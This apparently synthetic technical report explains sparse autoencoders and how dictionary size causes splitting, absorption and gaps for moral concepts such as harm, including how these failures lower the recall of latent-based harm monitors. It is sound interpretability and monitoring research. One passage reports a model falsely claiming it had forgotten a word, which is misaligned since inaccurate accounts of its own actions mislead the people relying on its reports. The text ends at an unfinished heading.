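# Splitting, absorption and missing features for moral concepts in sparse autoencoders of different sizes

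## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and how moral concepts nest

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into units a person can understand. Each unit, or latent, is active on some texts and zero on the rest. Researchers can often tell what a latent responds to, such as a famous bridge, a security hole in computer code or a harmful request, by collecting the texts on which it is active. The latents together make up the SAE's dictionary. Researchers set the dictionary's size before training, and published dictionaries range from a few hundred latents to tens of millions.

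Dictionary size affects how an SAE represents any broad concept, such as harm, which covers physical injury, emotional abuse and financial exploitation. A small dictionary might contain a single latent for harm in general. A larger one might contain a latent for each kind but none for harm in general, a general latent that doesn't activate for one of the kinds, or no latent for a kind that the language model does represent. Anyone using SAEs to check a model needs to know which of these happens. But there is little evidence on moral concepts. Most measurements involve undisputed facts, such as a word's first letter, and the results may not carry over to harm or injustice.

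### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn adds its output to this list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Here, an activation is the list at one layer for one token. According to *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026), it typically contains between 768 and 8,192 numbers. Geometrically, an activation is an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

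The individual numbers in an activation mostly do not stand for single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers have therefore looked for concepts in directions, meaning fixed combinations of many numbers. On this view, called the linear representation hypothesis, the activation for a word in a story about a beating is roughly a sum of the directions for harm, the human body, past-tense narrative and other concepts, each weighted by how strongly the concept is present.

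The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports good support for a weak version of the hypothesis. Simple classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and adding a direction to an activation can shift the model's output towards the matching concept. The survey still treats the hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. Days and months are an exception. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that the model Mistral-7B arranges them in rings, and that moving an activation around a ring changes which day or month the model predicts. A ring needs two dimensions. If harm also has two dimensions, with severity varying along one and the kind of harm along the other, then no single direction represents harm, and a dictionary of single directions can only cover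 it with several entries that each capture a part.

A model also has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Guha illustrates this with lists of three numbers, where [1, 0, 0] stands for "cat" and [0, 1, 0] for "dog". If every concept needs a direction at right angles to all the others, there is room for only one more. Many more concepts fit if their directions can overlap a little. A reading of "cat" then picks up a trace of "dog" whenever a dog is present, but this does little harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once. This arrangement is called superposition. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), it depends on a nonlinear step that filters out the traces, and a purely linear network keeps at most as many features as it has dimensions and discards the rest.

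Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many dimensions a model needs to store a given number of features. Suppose a model represents *m* features, at most *k* of them are active on any one text, and a weighted sum of the activation must recover the strength of each feature to within an error ε. If any two feature directions overlap by less than ε/*k*, the interference from the active features adds up to less than ε, so the error stays within the limit. Suitably scaled random directions meet this condition once the number of dimensions is of the order of *k*² log *m*. Squaring *m* therefore only doubles the dimensions required, whereas doubling *k* roughly quadruples them. The proof shows that this many features can fit, but not whether language models store them this way, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large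 models as a hypothesis.

### What an SAE computes

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, then it should be possible to recover both the stock and the few. An SAE does this approximately, in two steps. The encoder takes the activation *x* and computes one number for every latent:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a table of weights and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ a list of constants, both of which the SAE acquires in training. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

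$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $v_i$ of one latent. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is therefore a constant plus the decoder directions of the active latents, each scaled by how active its latent is. Training adjusts all the weights so as to make a loss as small as possible on average over a great many activations. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use, the loss is

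$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert v_i \rVert_2$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The sum on the right is the sparsity penalty, which increases in proportion to each latent's activity, and λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Each activity is multiplied by the length of $v_i$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the activities and stretching the decoder directions to compensate, with no gain in sparsity. Penalizing the number of active latents would be more natural, but as Barez and colleagues explain, that number does not change smoothly with the weights and so provides no useful gradient for training. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active latents for each token.

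Researchers control an SAE's width, which is the number of latents in the dictionary, and its L0, which is the average number active on one token. They set L0 through λ or directly through *k*. A wide dictionary can still have a low L0. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, even with about 34 million in the dictionary.

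Much of the literature, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, uses "feature" both for what the language model represents and for the units of the SAE. This report uses "feature" only for the former and calls the SAE's units "latents", because a latent may or may not match a feature. The SAE's training loss has terms for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, but none that rewards having one latent per concept. If a latent does line up with harm, the match is a by-product of training, and researchers have to check it.

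### Probes, precision and recall

The usual standard of comparison for such a check is a linear probe. A researcher collects texts, labels each as describing harm or not, records the model's activations, and fits a weighted sum of the activation values that best separates the two groups. Unlike a latent, the probe is trained on the labels. A *k*-sparse probe is also trained on the labels, but it can use only *k* latents of an SAE, which the researcher selects for how well they predict the label. Comparing *k* = 1 with *k* = 2 shows whether one latent is enough to pick out a concept or a second carries part of it. *Tree SAE* (2026) counts a concept as split when an additional latent raises the probe's score by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

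Probes have limits that matter more for harm than for spelling. Barez and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the activation, since later layers of the model may never use it. A probe can also succeed by detecting something correlated with the target. For example, a probe for harm might rely on words such as "victim" and "police". A failed probe does not establish that the concept is absent.

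Precision and recall measure how good a detector is. For example, a latent might fire on 60 of 1,000 messages. If 100 of the 1,000 messages describe harm, and the latent fires on 57 of those, its precision (the share of its firings that are correct) is 95% and its recall (the share of true cases on which it fires) is 57%. Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. In this example it is about 0.71.

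Poor recall is easy to overlook because researchers usually name a latent by reading the texts on which it fires, and those texts are evidence only about its precision. In an early example, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a latent that fires only on apostrophes, but not on all apostrophes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) make the same point in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* with a latent for harmful requests. The texts that activate this latent cannot show how many harmful requests it misses.

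Tian and colleagues measured this. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 passages on which the latent fired and had it write ten similar ones. They then measured the share of new passages on which the latent fired, which they call sensitivity. In an SAE of about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested scored at least 0.9 for readability, and 82 of those (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages. These failures seem to be real, because human judges found 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, against 83% for genuine examples.

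Researchers control both L0 and dictionary width, and both affect recall. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested latents for the first letter of a word and found high precision and low recall when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider dictionaries across seven SAE designs. They excluded 79% of latents in their widest dictionaries, mostly because those latents were too rare or too dependent on long context to test, so the comparison probably favours simple latents. The problem may be worst for rare latents. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), which studies SAEs for the small model GPT-2, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as width increased from 3,072 to 12,288, while that of common latents stayed above 0.95. The number of active latents also increased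 with width, so it is hard to attribute the drop to width alone.

### Three ways to lose a case of harm

Suppose a language model reads three short reports and represents both harm and the kind of harm in each. In the first, a man breaks his brother's arm in a quarrel. In the second, a husband tells his wife every evening that nobody else would put up with her. In the third, a carer moves a pensioner's savings into her own account.

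In a small dictionary, one latent might fire on all three reports. If a larger dictionary replaces it with separate latents for injury, emotional abuse and financial exploitation, feature splitting has occurred. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states the condition in terms of sets: the cases on which the broad latent fires are roughly the union of the cases on which the narrow ones fire, and the narrow sets hardly overlap. Bricken and colleagues named the phenomenon after finding one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a dictionary of 512 and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Monitoring all the narrow latents catches whatever the broad one caught, but a researcher who has found two of the three has no obvious way of knowing about the third.

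Feature absorption is harder to notice because the larger dictionary still has a latent that appears to represent harm in general. It fires on the broken arm and the insults but not on the report about the savings. A latent for financial exploitation fires there instead, and its decoder direction includes the direction for harm along with its own. The reconstruction is as accurate as if both latents had fired, but one fewer is active, so the sparsity penalty favors this arrangement. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with spelling. One latent fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word supplied the direction for starting with S.

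A coverage gap exists when the language model represents financial exploitation but no latent stands for it. A probe could pick out the report about the savings, but the dictionary only has latents for banks, old age and family, and whatever these do not capture ends up in the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of latents is incomplete. Gaps are hard to prove because a latent may exist that nobody has found. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, reports no confident match for loyalty and betrayal, and attributes this to a sample of only 50,000 documents, not to the model lacking the concept of loyalty.

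### Why moral concepts are likely candidates

Chanin and colleagues show that strict feature hierarchies, in which a child feature never occurs without its parent, produce absorption. Many moral concepts nest this way, often several levels deep. Stealing from a pensioner is a case of financial exploitation, which is a case of harm, and at each step a specific latent could fire in place of a more general one. Harm is also so general that its cases have little in common on the surface, so almost any frequent situation in which people suffer could get its own latent.

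Moral concepts fit the definition only loosely, however. The word "short" always starts with S, but people don't always count an injury as a harm. Most would not call a surgeon's incision a harm, and they might or might not call a boxing injury one. Absorption depends on how the language model represents these cases, not on how a philosopher would classify them. A test on spelling cannot establish how the model represents them.

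Moral categories also overlap. Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few psychological domains, places cruelty and violence under care and harm. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* labelled latents using definitions that place fraud and exploitation under fairness and cheating. The carer who takes the savings fits both categories. A dictionary might activate an unfairness latent on this example but not the harm latent, and it would be hard to tell whether the dictionary or the label was wrong.

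Moral values can be implicit as well as explicit, and *MFTCXplain* (2025), which introduces a collection of hate speech with moral labels, notes that explicitly moral language is uncommon in everyday interaction. The sentence about the carer, for example, contains no moral word. A latent that responded only to words such as "cruel" and "abuse" would look like a harm latent but miss that sentence, even without absorption. Tests on first letters don't have this problem, because the letter is always present.

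These difficulties partly explain why researchers keep using spelling tasks. *Tree SAE*, one of the newer attempts to build hierarchy into the dictionary, still measures absorption and splitting on first letters. Dalili and Mahdavi also measure absorption on families of related concepts in GPT-2. Measuring recall for harm, by contrast, requires someone to decide first which texts are harmful, and people disagree about that.

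Low recall matters in practice when a monitor raises an alarm whenever a model's harm latent fires. With the 57% recall in the example above, the monitor misses 43 of every 100 harmful messages. Even high overall recall can hide a gap. If financial exploitation makes up 5% of the harmful messages in a test, a latent that misses all of them loses only five points of recall, so the monitor looks sound even though it fails to detect an entire kind of harm. Chanin and colleagues raise this worry about latents that are supposed to track bias or deceptive behaviour.

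Barez and colleagues suggest that a probe may be more reliable than an SAE for a concept known in advance. But a probe needs labelled examples, and someone has to think of a concept such as financial exploitation before they can label examples of it. Much of the appeal of SAEs is that they can find distinctions nobody was looking for. For example, one of the three base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues examined responded to strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction they had not expected the model to make.

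## Why the training objective splits and absorbs concepts

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can say for certain which latents an SAE trained on it should contain. Toy models avoid this problem because the researcher invents the features. The researcher makes up a few, decides how often each one occurs, and produces artificial activations by adding up the directions of the features that are present. After training an SAE on these activations, the researcher can compare its latents with the invented features. In such tests, an SAE can reconstruct every activation almost perfectly and still have the wrong latents. Which mistakes it makes depends largely on the size of the dictionary and on which features tend to occur together.

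### Harm and torture: a worked example

Suppose a language model represents harm on 25% of inputs and torture on 5%, and torture never occurs without harm. Each concept has a direction of length 1, the two directions are at right angles, and a concept that is present always has strength 1. The activation then contains harm and torture on 5% of inputs, harm alone on 20%, and neither on 75%.

A dictionary with one latent for each concept can rebuild all of these exactly. The harm latent is active on 25% of inputs and the torture latent on 5%, so the L0 is 0.30. Every activity is 1 and both decoder directions have length 1, so the average L1 penalty (the sum of activities, before multiplication by λ) is also 0.30.

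But the torture latent could have a decoder direction that is the sum of harm and torture. It would then rebuild the whole activation for a torture case by itself, and the harm latent could stay off. The encoder can keep it off by subtracting the torture direction from the harm direction when it computes the harm latent's activity, which is then 1 for harm alone and 1 − 1 = 0 for harm with torture. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the L0 falls to 0.25. The L1 penalty falls to 0.20 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.271, where √2 is the new length of the torture latent's decoder direction. The training loss is lower than before, but the harm latent's recall has dropped to 80% because it misses the torture cases, which are the most serious.

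A larger dictionary can have latents for other kinds of harm. The table covers the case where each additional kind also occurs on 5% of inputs, always with harm and never with another kind.

| Kinds of harm with their own latent | L0, separate latents | L0, absorption | L1 penalty, separate latents | L1 penalty, absorption | Recall of harm latent under absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.271 | 80% |
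| 2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.291 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.312 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.333 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.354 | 0% |

The saving grows with each new latent, and the harm latent's recall falls by 20 points each time. In this example, absorption becomes feature splitting once five kinds of harm have their own latents, because the harm latent then never fires and the specific latents divide all its cases among them.

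### The proof and the four-feature experiment

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss for any nested pair of features at right angles. They describe a range of possible SAEs with a number δ, which runs from 0 for separate latents to 1 for full absorption. Writing $f_1$ for the parent direction and $f_2$ for the child direction, the encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $v$ of the two latents are

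$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \quad v_1 = f_1, \quad v_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

When the parent occurs alone, its latent has activity 1 and the child's latent is off. When both occur, the parent latent has activity 1 − δ and the child latent has activity 1. The reconstruction is then $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1$, which equals $f_1 + f_2$ whatever the value of δ. The reconstruction error is therefore always zero, and only the sparsity penalty varies. If both features occur with probability $p_{11}$ and the parent alone with probability $p_{10}$, the average sum of activities is

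$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls steadily as δ rises, provided the child ever occurs. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss, and every step towards absorption along this path reduces it.

The sum counts only activities, so for harm and torture it gives 0.25 at full absorption, whereas the earlier calculation gave 0.271. Absorption also lowers the penalty when each activity is multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. The average is then $p_{11}(1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}) + p_{10}$, which falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, so the saving doesn't come only from lengthening the torture latent's decoder direction without penalty.

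The proof compares only the SAEs within this range, so it does not rule out a better solution with a quite different arrangement. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a stronger result from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. For two nested features, the best possible dictionary has one entry for the parent and one for the parent and child combined. That result assumes an ideal method of choosing the activities for each input, whereas an SAE can only use its encoder.

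Chanin and colleagues also tested whether training produces absorption in practice. They created four features at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. One was present on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, the same frequencies as in the harm and torture example. They then trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million artificial activations. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature exactly. The researchers next nested one of the rare features within the common one, so that it occurred only when the common one did, and kept its overall frequency at 5%. The common feature's latent now stopped firing whenever the nested feature was present, and the nested feature's latent had a decoder direction that combined the two. The other two latents remained correct. Since the researchers had changed only how these two features occurred together,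 nesting must have caused the absorption.

Absorption does not require an L1 penalty. Chanin and colleagues also found it in an SAE that has no penalty and instead keeps only the most active latents, an average of two per input. The experiment used 12 features: a parent present on 40% of inputs, a child present on 60% of the parent's inputs, and ten others each present on 15% of inputs. An average input therefore had 2.14 features, slightly more than the SAE could represent with separate latents. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is within the limit of two. If the limit were well above 2.14, neither absorption nor separate latents would have an obvious advantage in reconstruction, but the experiment did not test that case.

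### Composition: a latent for red triangles

Sparsity can also favour the wrong latents when features are not nested. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) cites Demian Till's observation of feature composition, in which an SAE may learn a "red triangle" latent although the underlying features are "red" and "triangle".

Suppose every input describes a triangle, square or circle that is red, blue or green. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent all the inputs with two active at a time. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. If the colour and shape directions are at right angles and each latent's direction has length 1, the L1 penalty falls from 2 to √2, or about 1.41. The nine-latent dictionary is sparser and just as accurate, but it has no latent for red.

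Composition gives each combination of properties its own latent, so ten colours and ten shapes need 100 latents, compared with 20 if each property has its own. A dictionary of intermediate size might have combined latents for only the most common pairs. If "red triangle" were one of them, the "red" latent could fire on everything red except triangles. This would look just like absorption to someone checking the latent's recall. The difference is that redness and triangularity often occur without each other, whereas torture always involves harm.

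Many such combinations involve moral concepts. Cruelty and animals each occur without the other, but a large dictionary could contain a latent for cruelty to animals that replaces both. The four-feature experiment could not have produced composition because its dictionary had only four latents, one per feature. Its success with independent features therefore does not show that a much wider SAE would recover them.

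### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has fewer specific latents to take cases away from the general one. But if it is too small to give torture a latent, the harm latent takes on part of torture's direction, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging. They trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent present on 25% of inputs and a child present on 5%, again always with its parent. The latent's direction was mostly the parent's, with a component of the child's about a quarter as large.

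The cause is the squared reconstruction error, which penalizes one large mistake more than several small ones. If the single latent points exactly along harm, the squared error is 0 on harm alone and 1 on torture cases, for an average of 0.05 over all inputs. Tilting the direction about 13 degrees towards torture raises the error on harm alone to about 0.05 but cuts the error on torture cases to 0.55. The average falls to 0.038, the lowest possible with one direction if the encoder and decoder share it and there are no added constants. The tilted direction's torture component is 0.24 times its harm component, close to the experimental result. A stronger sparsity penalty does not prevent this tilt, because the harm latent is already active whenever torture occurs.

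In this nested case the tilted latent still detects harm correctly, since no input contains torture without harm. Features that are only correlated cause more trouble. If stories about police often involve harm, a harm latent that includes some of the police direction may fire weakly on a harmless story about police. Chanin and colleagues tested this by making a second feature present on 20% of inputs with the first feature and 10% of inputs without it. An SAE with one latent mixed the two features when the L1 coefficient was 0.001 but not when it was 0.1. When they reversed the correlation, the latent took on a negative component of the second feature, and a higher penalty made no difference. With two latents the SAE recovered both features correctly in each case, so a wide enough dictionary prevents hedging between correlated features, but the second latent makes absorption possible when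 the features are nested.

To look for hedging in real language models, the same researchers took trained SAEs, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move away from the new one's. They compared this movement with the movement in a copy trained for just as long without the new latents, and subtracted the amount expected from random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents trained on Gemma-2-2b, hedging was far worse at 4,096 latents and below, but every SAE showed some. In one case they added a single latent, which came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most of this direction responded to "rel", an attribute used in such links.

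The measurements stop at 65,536 latents, so they cannot show how much hedging remains in dictionaries with millions of latents. If the language model has more features than any dictionary has latents, as these researchers think likely, a single SAE can hedge some features and absorb others. For example, its harm latent could include traces of a rare kind of harm that has no latent of its own, and also fail to fire on a common kind that does.

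### Too few or too many active latents

Even a dictionary with exactly one latent per feature can mix features in its latents if its L0 does not match the average number of features present on an input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with 50 randomly correlated features at right angles in 100 dimensions. An average of 11 features were present on each input. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct but others mixed features.

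Too low an L0 causes mixing for much the same reason as too few latents. If an SAE can use only five latents to represent 11 features, it can reduce its error by having each latent include parts of other features that tend to be present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared an SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with one built by hand from the true features and held to the same L0. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for the hand-built one. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the expected error, so training will move away from it even if it starts there. This happened in a smaller experiment with five features, where the true L0 was 2 and the SAE's L0 was set to 1.8.

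Researchers often compare SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0, but in these toy models that comparison would lead them to choose the wrong dictionary. Raising a low L0 later in training does not always correct the features. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 still learned the right ones.

The right L0 for a real language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the decoder directions overlap, because latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, overlap rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and latents were most useful for detecting known concepts near the same L0. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is rough, and there may be no single correct value.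 At an L0 of 750, the researchers saw signs that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed.

These experiments used correlated features with no strict nesting, so they do not show that the right L0 would prevent absorption. With harm and torture, the true L0 is 0.30, and training with an L1 penalty lowers the loss by reducing L0 to 0.25. Increasing L0 to avoid mixing also reduces sparsity, and with it some of the readability that sparse latents are supposed to provide.

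### When specific kinds merge into a general latent

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calculates when an SAE would do better to drop its specific latents and keep only a general one. In its model, each kind of harm has a direction $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is the harm direction shared by all kinds, $r_i$ is the direction particular to one kind, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the particular part. The directions $v$ and $r_i$ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If $k$ kinds are present at once, the activation is the sum of their combined directions $v + \alpha r_i$.

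The model charges a fixed price λ for each active latent, however active it is. Using a specific latent for each kind costs λ*k* and leaves no error. Using one latent for *v* costs only λ but leaves out all the particular parts, for a squared error of α²*k*. The general latent is at least as cheap when

$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 when two kinds of harm are present and about 0.31 when five are. Merging saves more when more kinds occur together. When only one kind is present, each option uses one latent, and the specific latent is always better because it leaves no error.

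Zhang and colleagues call this merging "absorption", but its effects are almost the reverse of those in the harm and torture example. The merged harm latent fires on every case of harm, and torture and fraud have no latents of their own, so a monitor using these latents would catch all the harm but could not tell one kind from another. An appendix to *HiPACE* acknowledges that researchers use the word in several senses and that the formula does not predict the missed cases that Chanin and colleagues measured. The formula also compares only two extreme dictionaries, and neither has a general latent that fails to fire on some cases of its concept.

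The evidence for the threshold is strongest in artificial data. A direct comparison of the two losses agreed with the threshold to within 15% in all 30 settings, but this mainly checks the algebra. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs, the switch happened close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, each with 16 kinds, the SAEs kept a general latent as well as latents for the particular parts.

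Their test on a real model is harder to interpret. They used Pythia-160m, a small language model, and families of words such as a category and its members. They preregistered a prediction that a higher threshold would go with less merging, at a correlation of −0.6 or below. The result was +0.41, and most of it disappeared once they accounted for the number of words in each family. They then developed a different measure, based on decoder directions, and tried it on families they had set aside. This gave correlations of −0.605 at one layer and −0.914 at another, which randomly assembled families did not reproduce. The second test supports some link between word families and dictionary structure, but it supports the formula less strongly, because the researchers chose a different version of the measure for each layer and used family size instead of the number of kinds present at once.

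They also argue that hedging cannot explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they examined were closely aligned. But close alignment does not rule out hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe as changing both directions in the same way.

### Many features in few dimensions

Most of the experiments so far give each feature a direction at right angles to the rest. This leaves out superposition, the main reason for using SAEs. When features overlap, an SAE may fail to recover them even without nesting. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two features point in opposite directions and have strengths 1.0 and 0.8. They nearly cancel, so the SAE recovers the first with a strength of 0.2 and the second not at all.

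Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover the true features when they are so rare that hardly any input contains more than one. The proof assumes that features occur independently and leaves out the sparsity penalty, so it does not apply directly to moral concepts. Nested features such as harm and torture also cannot meet the rarity condition, because every input that contains torture also contains harm.

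Plascencia's experiments combined superposition with nesting by putting 256 features into 64 dimensions and varying the share of feature pairs in which one was nested inside the other. They were meant to map when an SAE recovers the true features and when it merges nested ones. In 200 training runs, covering ten combinations of nesting, penalty and dictionary size, no SAE recovered all the features, and none had a latent that met the study's definition of a merged pair. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method, covering all 165 planned combinations, gave the same result.

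Plascencia calls this outcome a diffuse phase. The SAEs rebuilt the activations almost perfectly, but their latents mostly pointed in directions that matched no single feature. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles, the typical feature's best match among the latents scored between 0.47 and 0.73, below the 0.95 the study required for a good match. In one setting, training for twice as long barely changed the score. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features with a good match from 0.1% to 3.6%, the largest improvement in that share among the main runs.

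These SAEs were far from sparse. In the dictionaries of 256 latents, about 75 to 123 latents were active on an average input that contained only four to eight features. Some of the mixing may therefore be the kind that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found when L0 was too high. The study also used a single set of random feature directions and a basic SAE design, and making more features nested also made them rarer. It shows that a proof about the best possible dictionary may not describe what training produces, but it does not show that absorption is unimportant in real models, where researchers have measured it.

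*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examines which concepts latents could represent, whatever the training. It treats a concept as a set of activations and uses this to give a common account of splitting, absorption and hierarchy. A latent with a ReLU is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates all the concept's cases from everything else. Requiring several latents to be active together allows more boundaries, but the region where they are all active can't have dents or holes.

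In the harm and torture example, a single boundary separates all the harm cases from the rest, so a latent with perfect recall is possible, but the SAE doesn't learn it because of the sparsity penalty. In a real language model, a single boundary may not separate harm from everything else. If the activation for a surgeon's incision lies between the activations for two stabbings, no single latent can include both stabbings and exclude the incision, and neither can a group of latents that must all be active. Two latents, one for each stabbing, could include both and exclude the incision. Representing such a concept accurately would require some splitting, however large the dictionary.

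### Where moral concepts may differ from the toy models

The absorption proof assumes that the child feature never occurs without its parent, which may not hold for moral concepts. In one variant of the four-feature experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time. Absorption became weaker but did not disappear. The parent latent's activity was 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. A monitor with a threshold of 0.7 would miss the parent in these cases, though one that counted any activity would still catch it.

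Latents also may not nest even when the human concepts they track nest strictly. *A Geometric View* examined first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2b, where the labels nest perfectly because every word that starts with "st" starts with "s". Nearly all the latents that fired in place of a first-letter latent also fired on many tokens that didn't start with that letter. One of them responded to "st" even when it came later in the word. Similarly, a latent that takes cases from a harm latent might track hospitals or money, with only some of its cases involving harm, and a search limited to obvious kinds of harm would miss it.

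The table for harm assumes that two kinds of harm never occur together, but a kidnapper may torture and threaten the same victim. If the latents for torture and threats each include the harm direction, the reconstruction contains twice as much of that direction as the activation. This error reduces the advantage of absorption when kinds of harm often occur together, but occasional overlap may not prevent it. In a toy model from *Feature Hedging*, a parent feature had three child features, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs, and an ordinary SAE still absorbed the parent into all three. If the children occurred independently, two or more of them were present on about 6% of the parent's inputs.

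The simplest toy models also give every feature a fixed strength, but harm varies in severity, from a bruise to a massacre. Chanin and colleagues tried varying the strength of the parent feature. An absorbing latent adds parent and child in a fixed proportion, so the parent latent has to supply any part of the parent feature that is still missing. When both features had strength 1, the parent latent had an activation of only 0.22. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, the parent latent did not fire at all. If a language model represents a clinical description of torture with a strong torture feature and a weaker harm feature, the harm latent could be inactive on that text and weakly active on a more graphic description.

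All of these calculations also assume that harm has a single direction that another latent can absorb. If harm instead has several dimensions, such as severity and intention, a torture latent might absorb only the part of harm that usually accompanies torture. The harm latents could then fire on some torture cases and not others, depending on how severe or deliberate the model represents the act to be. The toy models described here do not include a multidimensional parent feature, so they cannot be used to estimate how much recall it would lose.

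## What appears and what divides when the same model gets a larger dictionary

We don't know a real language model's features in advance, as we do a toy model's, so the nearest substitute is to train SAEs of several sizes on the same activations and compare them. Templeton and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Sonnet. They took activations from the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features, and trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. All three reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

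### San Francisco, earthquakes and inner conflict

The researchers looked for related latents by comparing decoder directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Latents with similar directions tended to have related meanings. For example, latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio were near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, while those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further away, and those for tourist attractions in other countries were further still.

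The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco. The middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each more specific than the original. Not all the new latents come from splitting. The two larger dictionaries also contain a group of earthquake latents, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seems related to earthquakes.

The count of eleven doesn't show whether the San Francisco latents together fire everywhere the original did, or whether one of them still represents the city as a whole, so absorption could have occurred here.

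The published example closest to moral concepts is the neighbourhood of a latent for inner conflict in the smallest dictionary. Latents about balancing trade-offs lie near latents about opposing principles and legal conflict, while latents about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt lie some distance away in the same neighbourhood. A single moral dilemma could involve both groups. For example, a nurse deciding whether to report a colleague might weigh two principles and feel guilty about either choice. But Templeton and colleagues found clean clusters only for immunology, not for inner conflict, and nearness alone cannot show that the guilt latents came from splitting a more general one.

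The inner conflict latent affects what the model writes. When asked to forget a word, Claude claimed it had, though a model of this type cannot do this. The latent was active just before the answer. When the latent was set to twice its highest normal value, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget.

They also found a general harm latent, which fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. They describe three neighbourhoods in detail, but none centres on this latent, so their comparison of dictionary sizes does not cover harm.

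### How common a concept must be to get a latent

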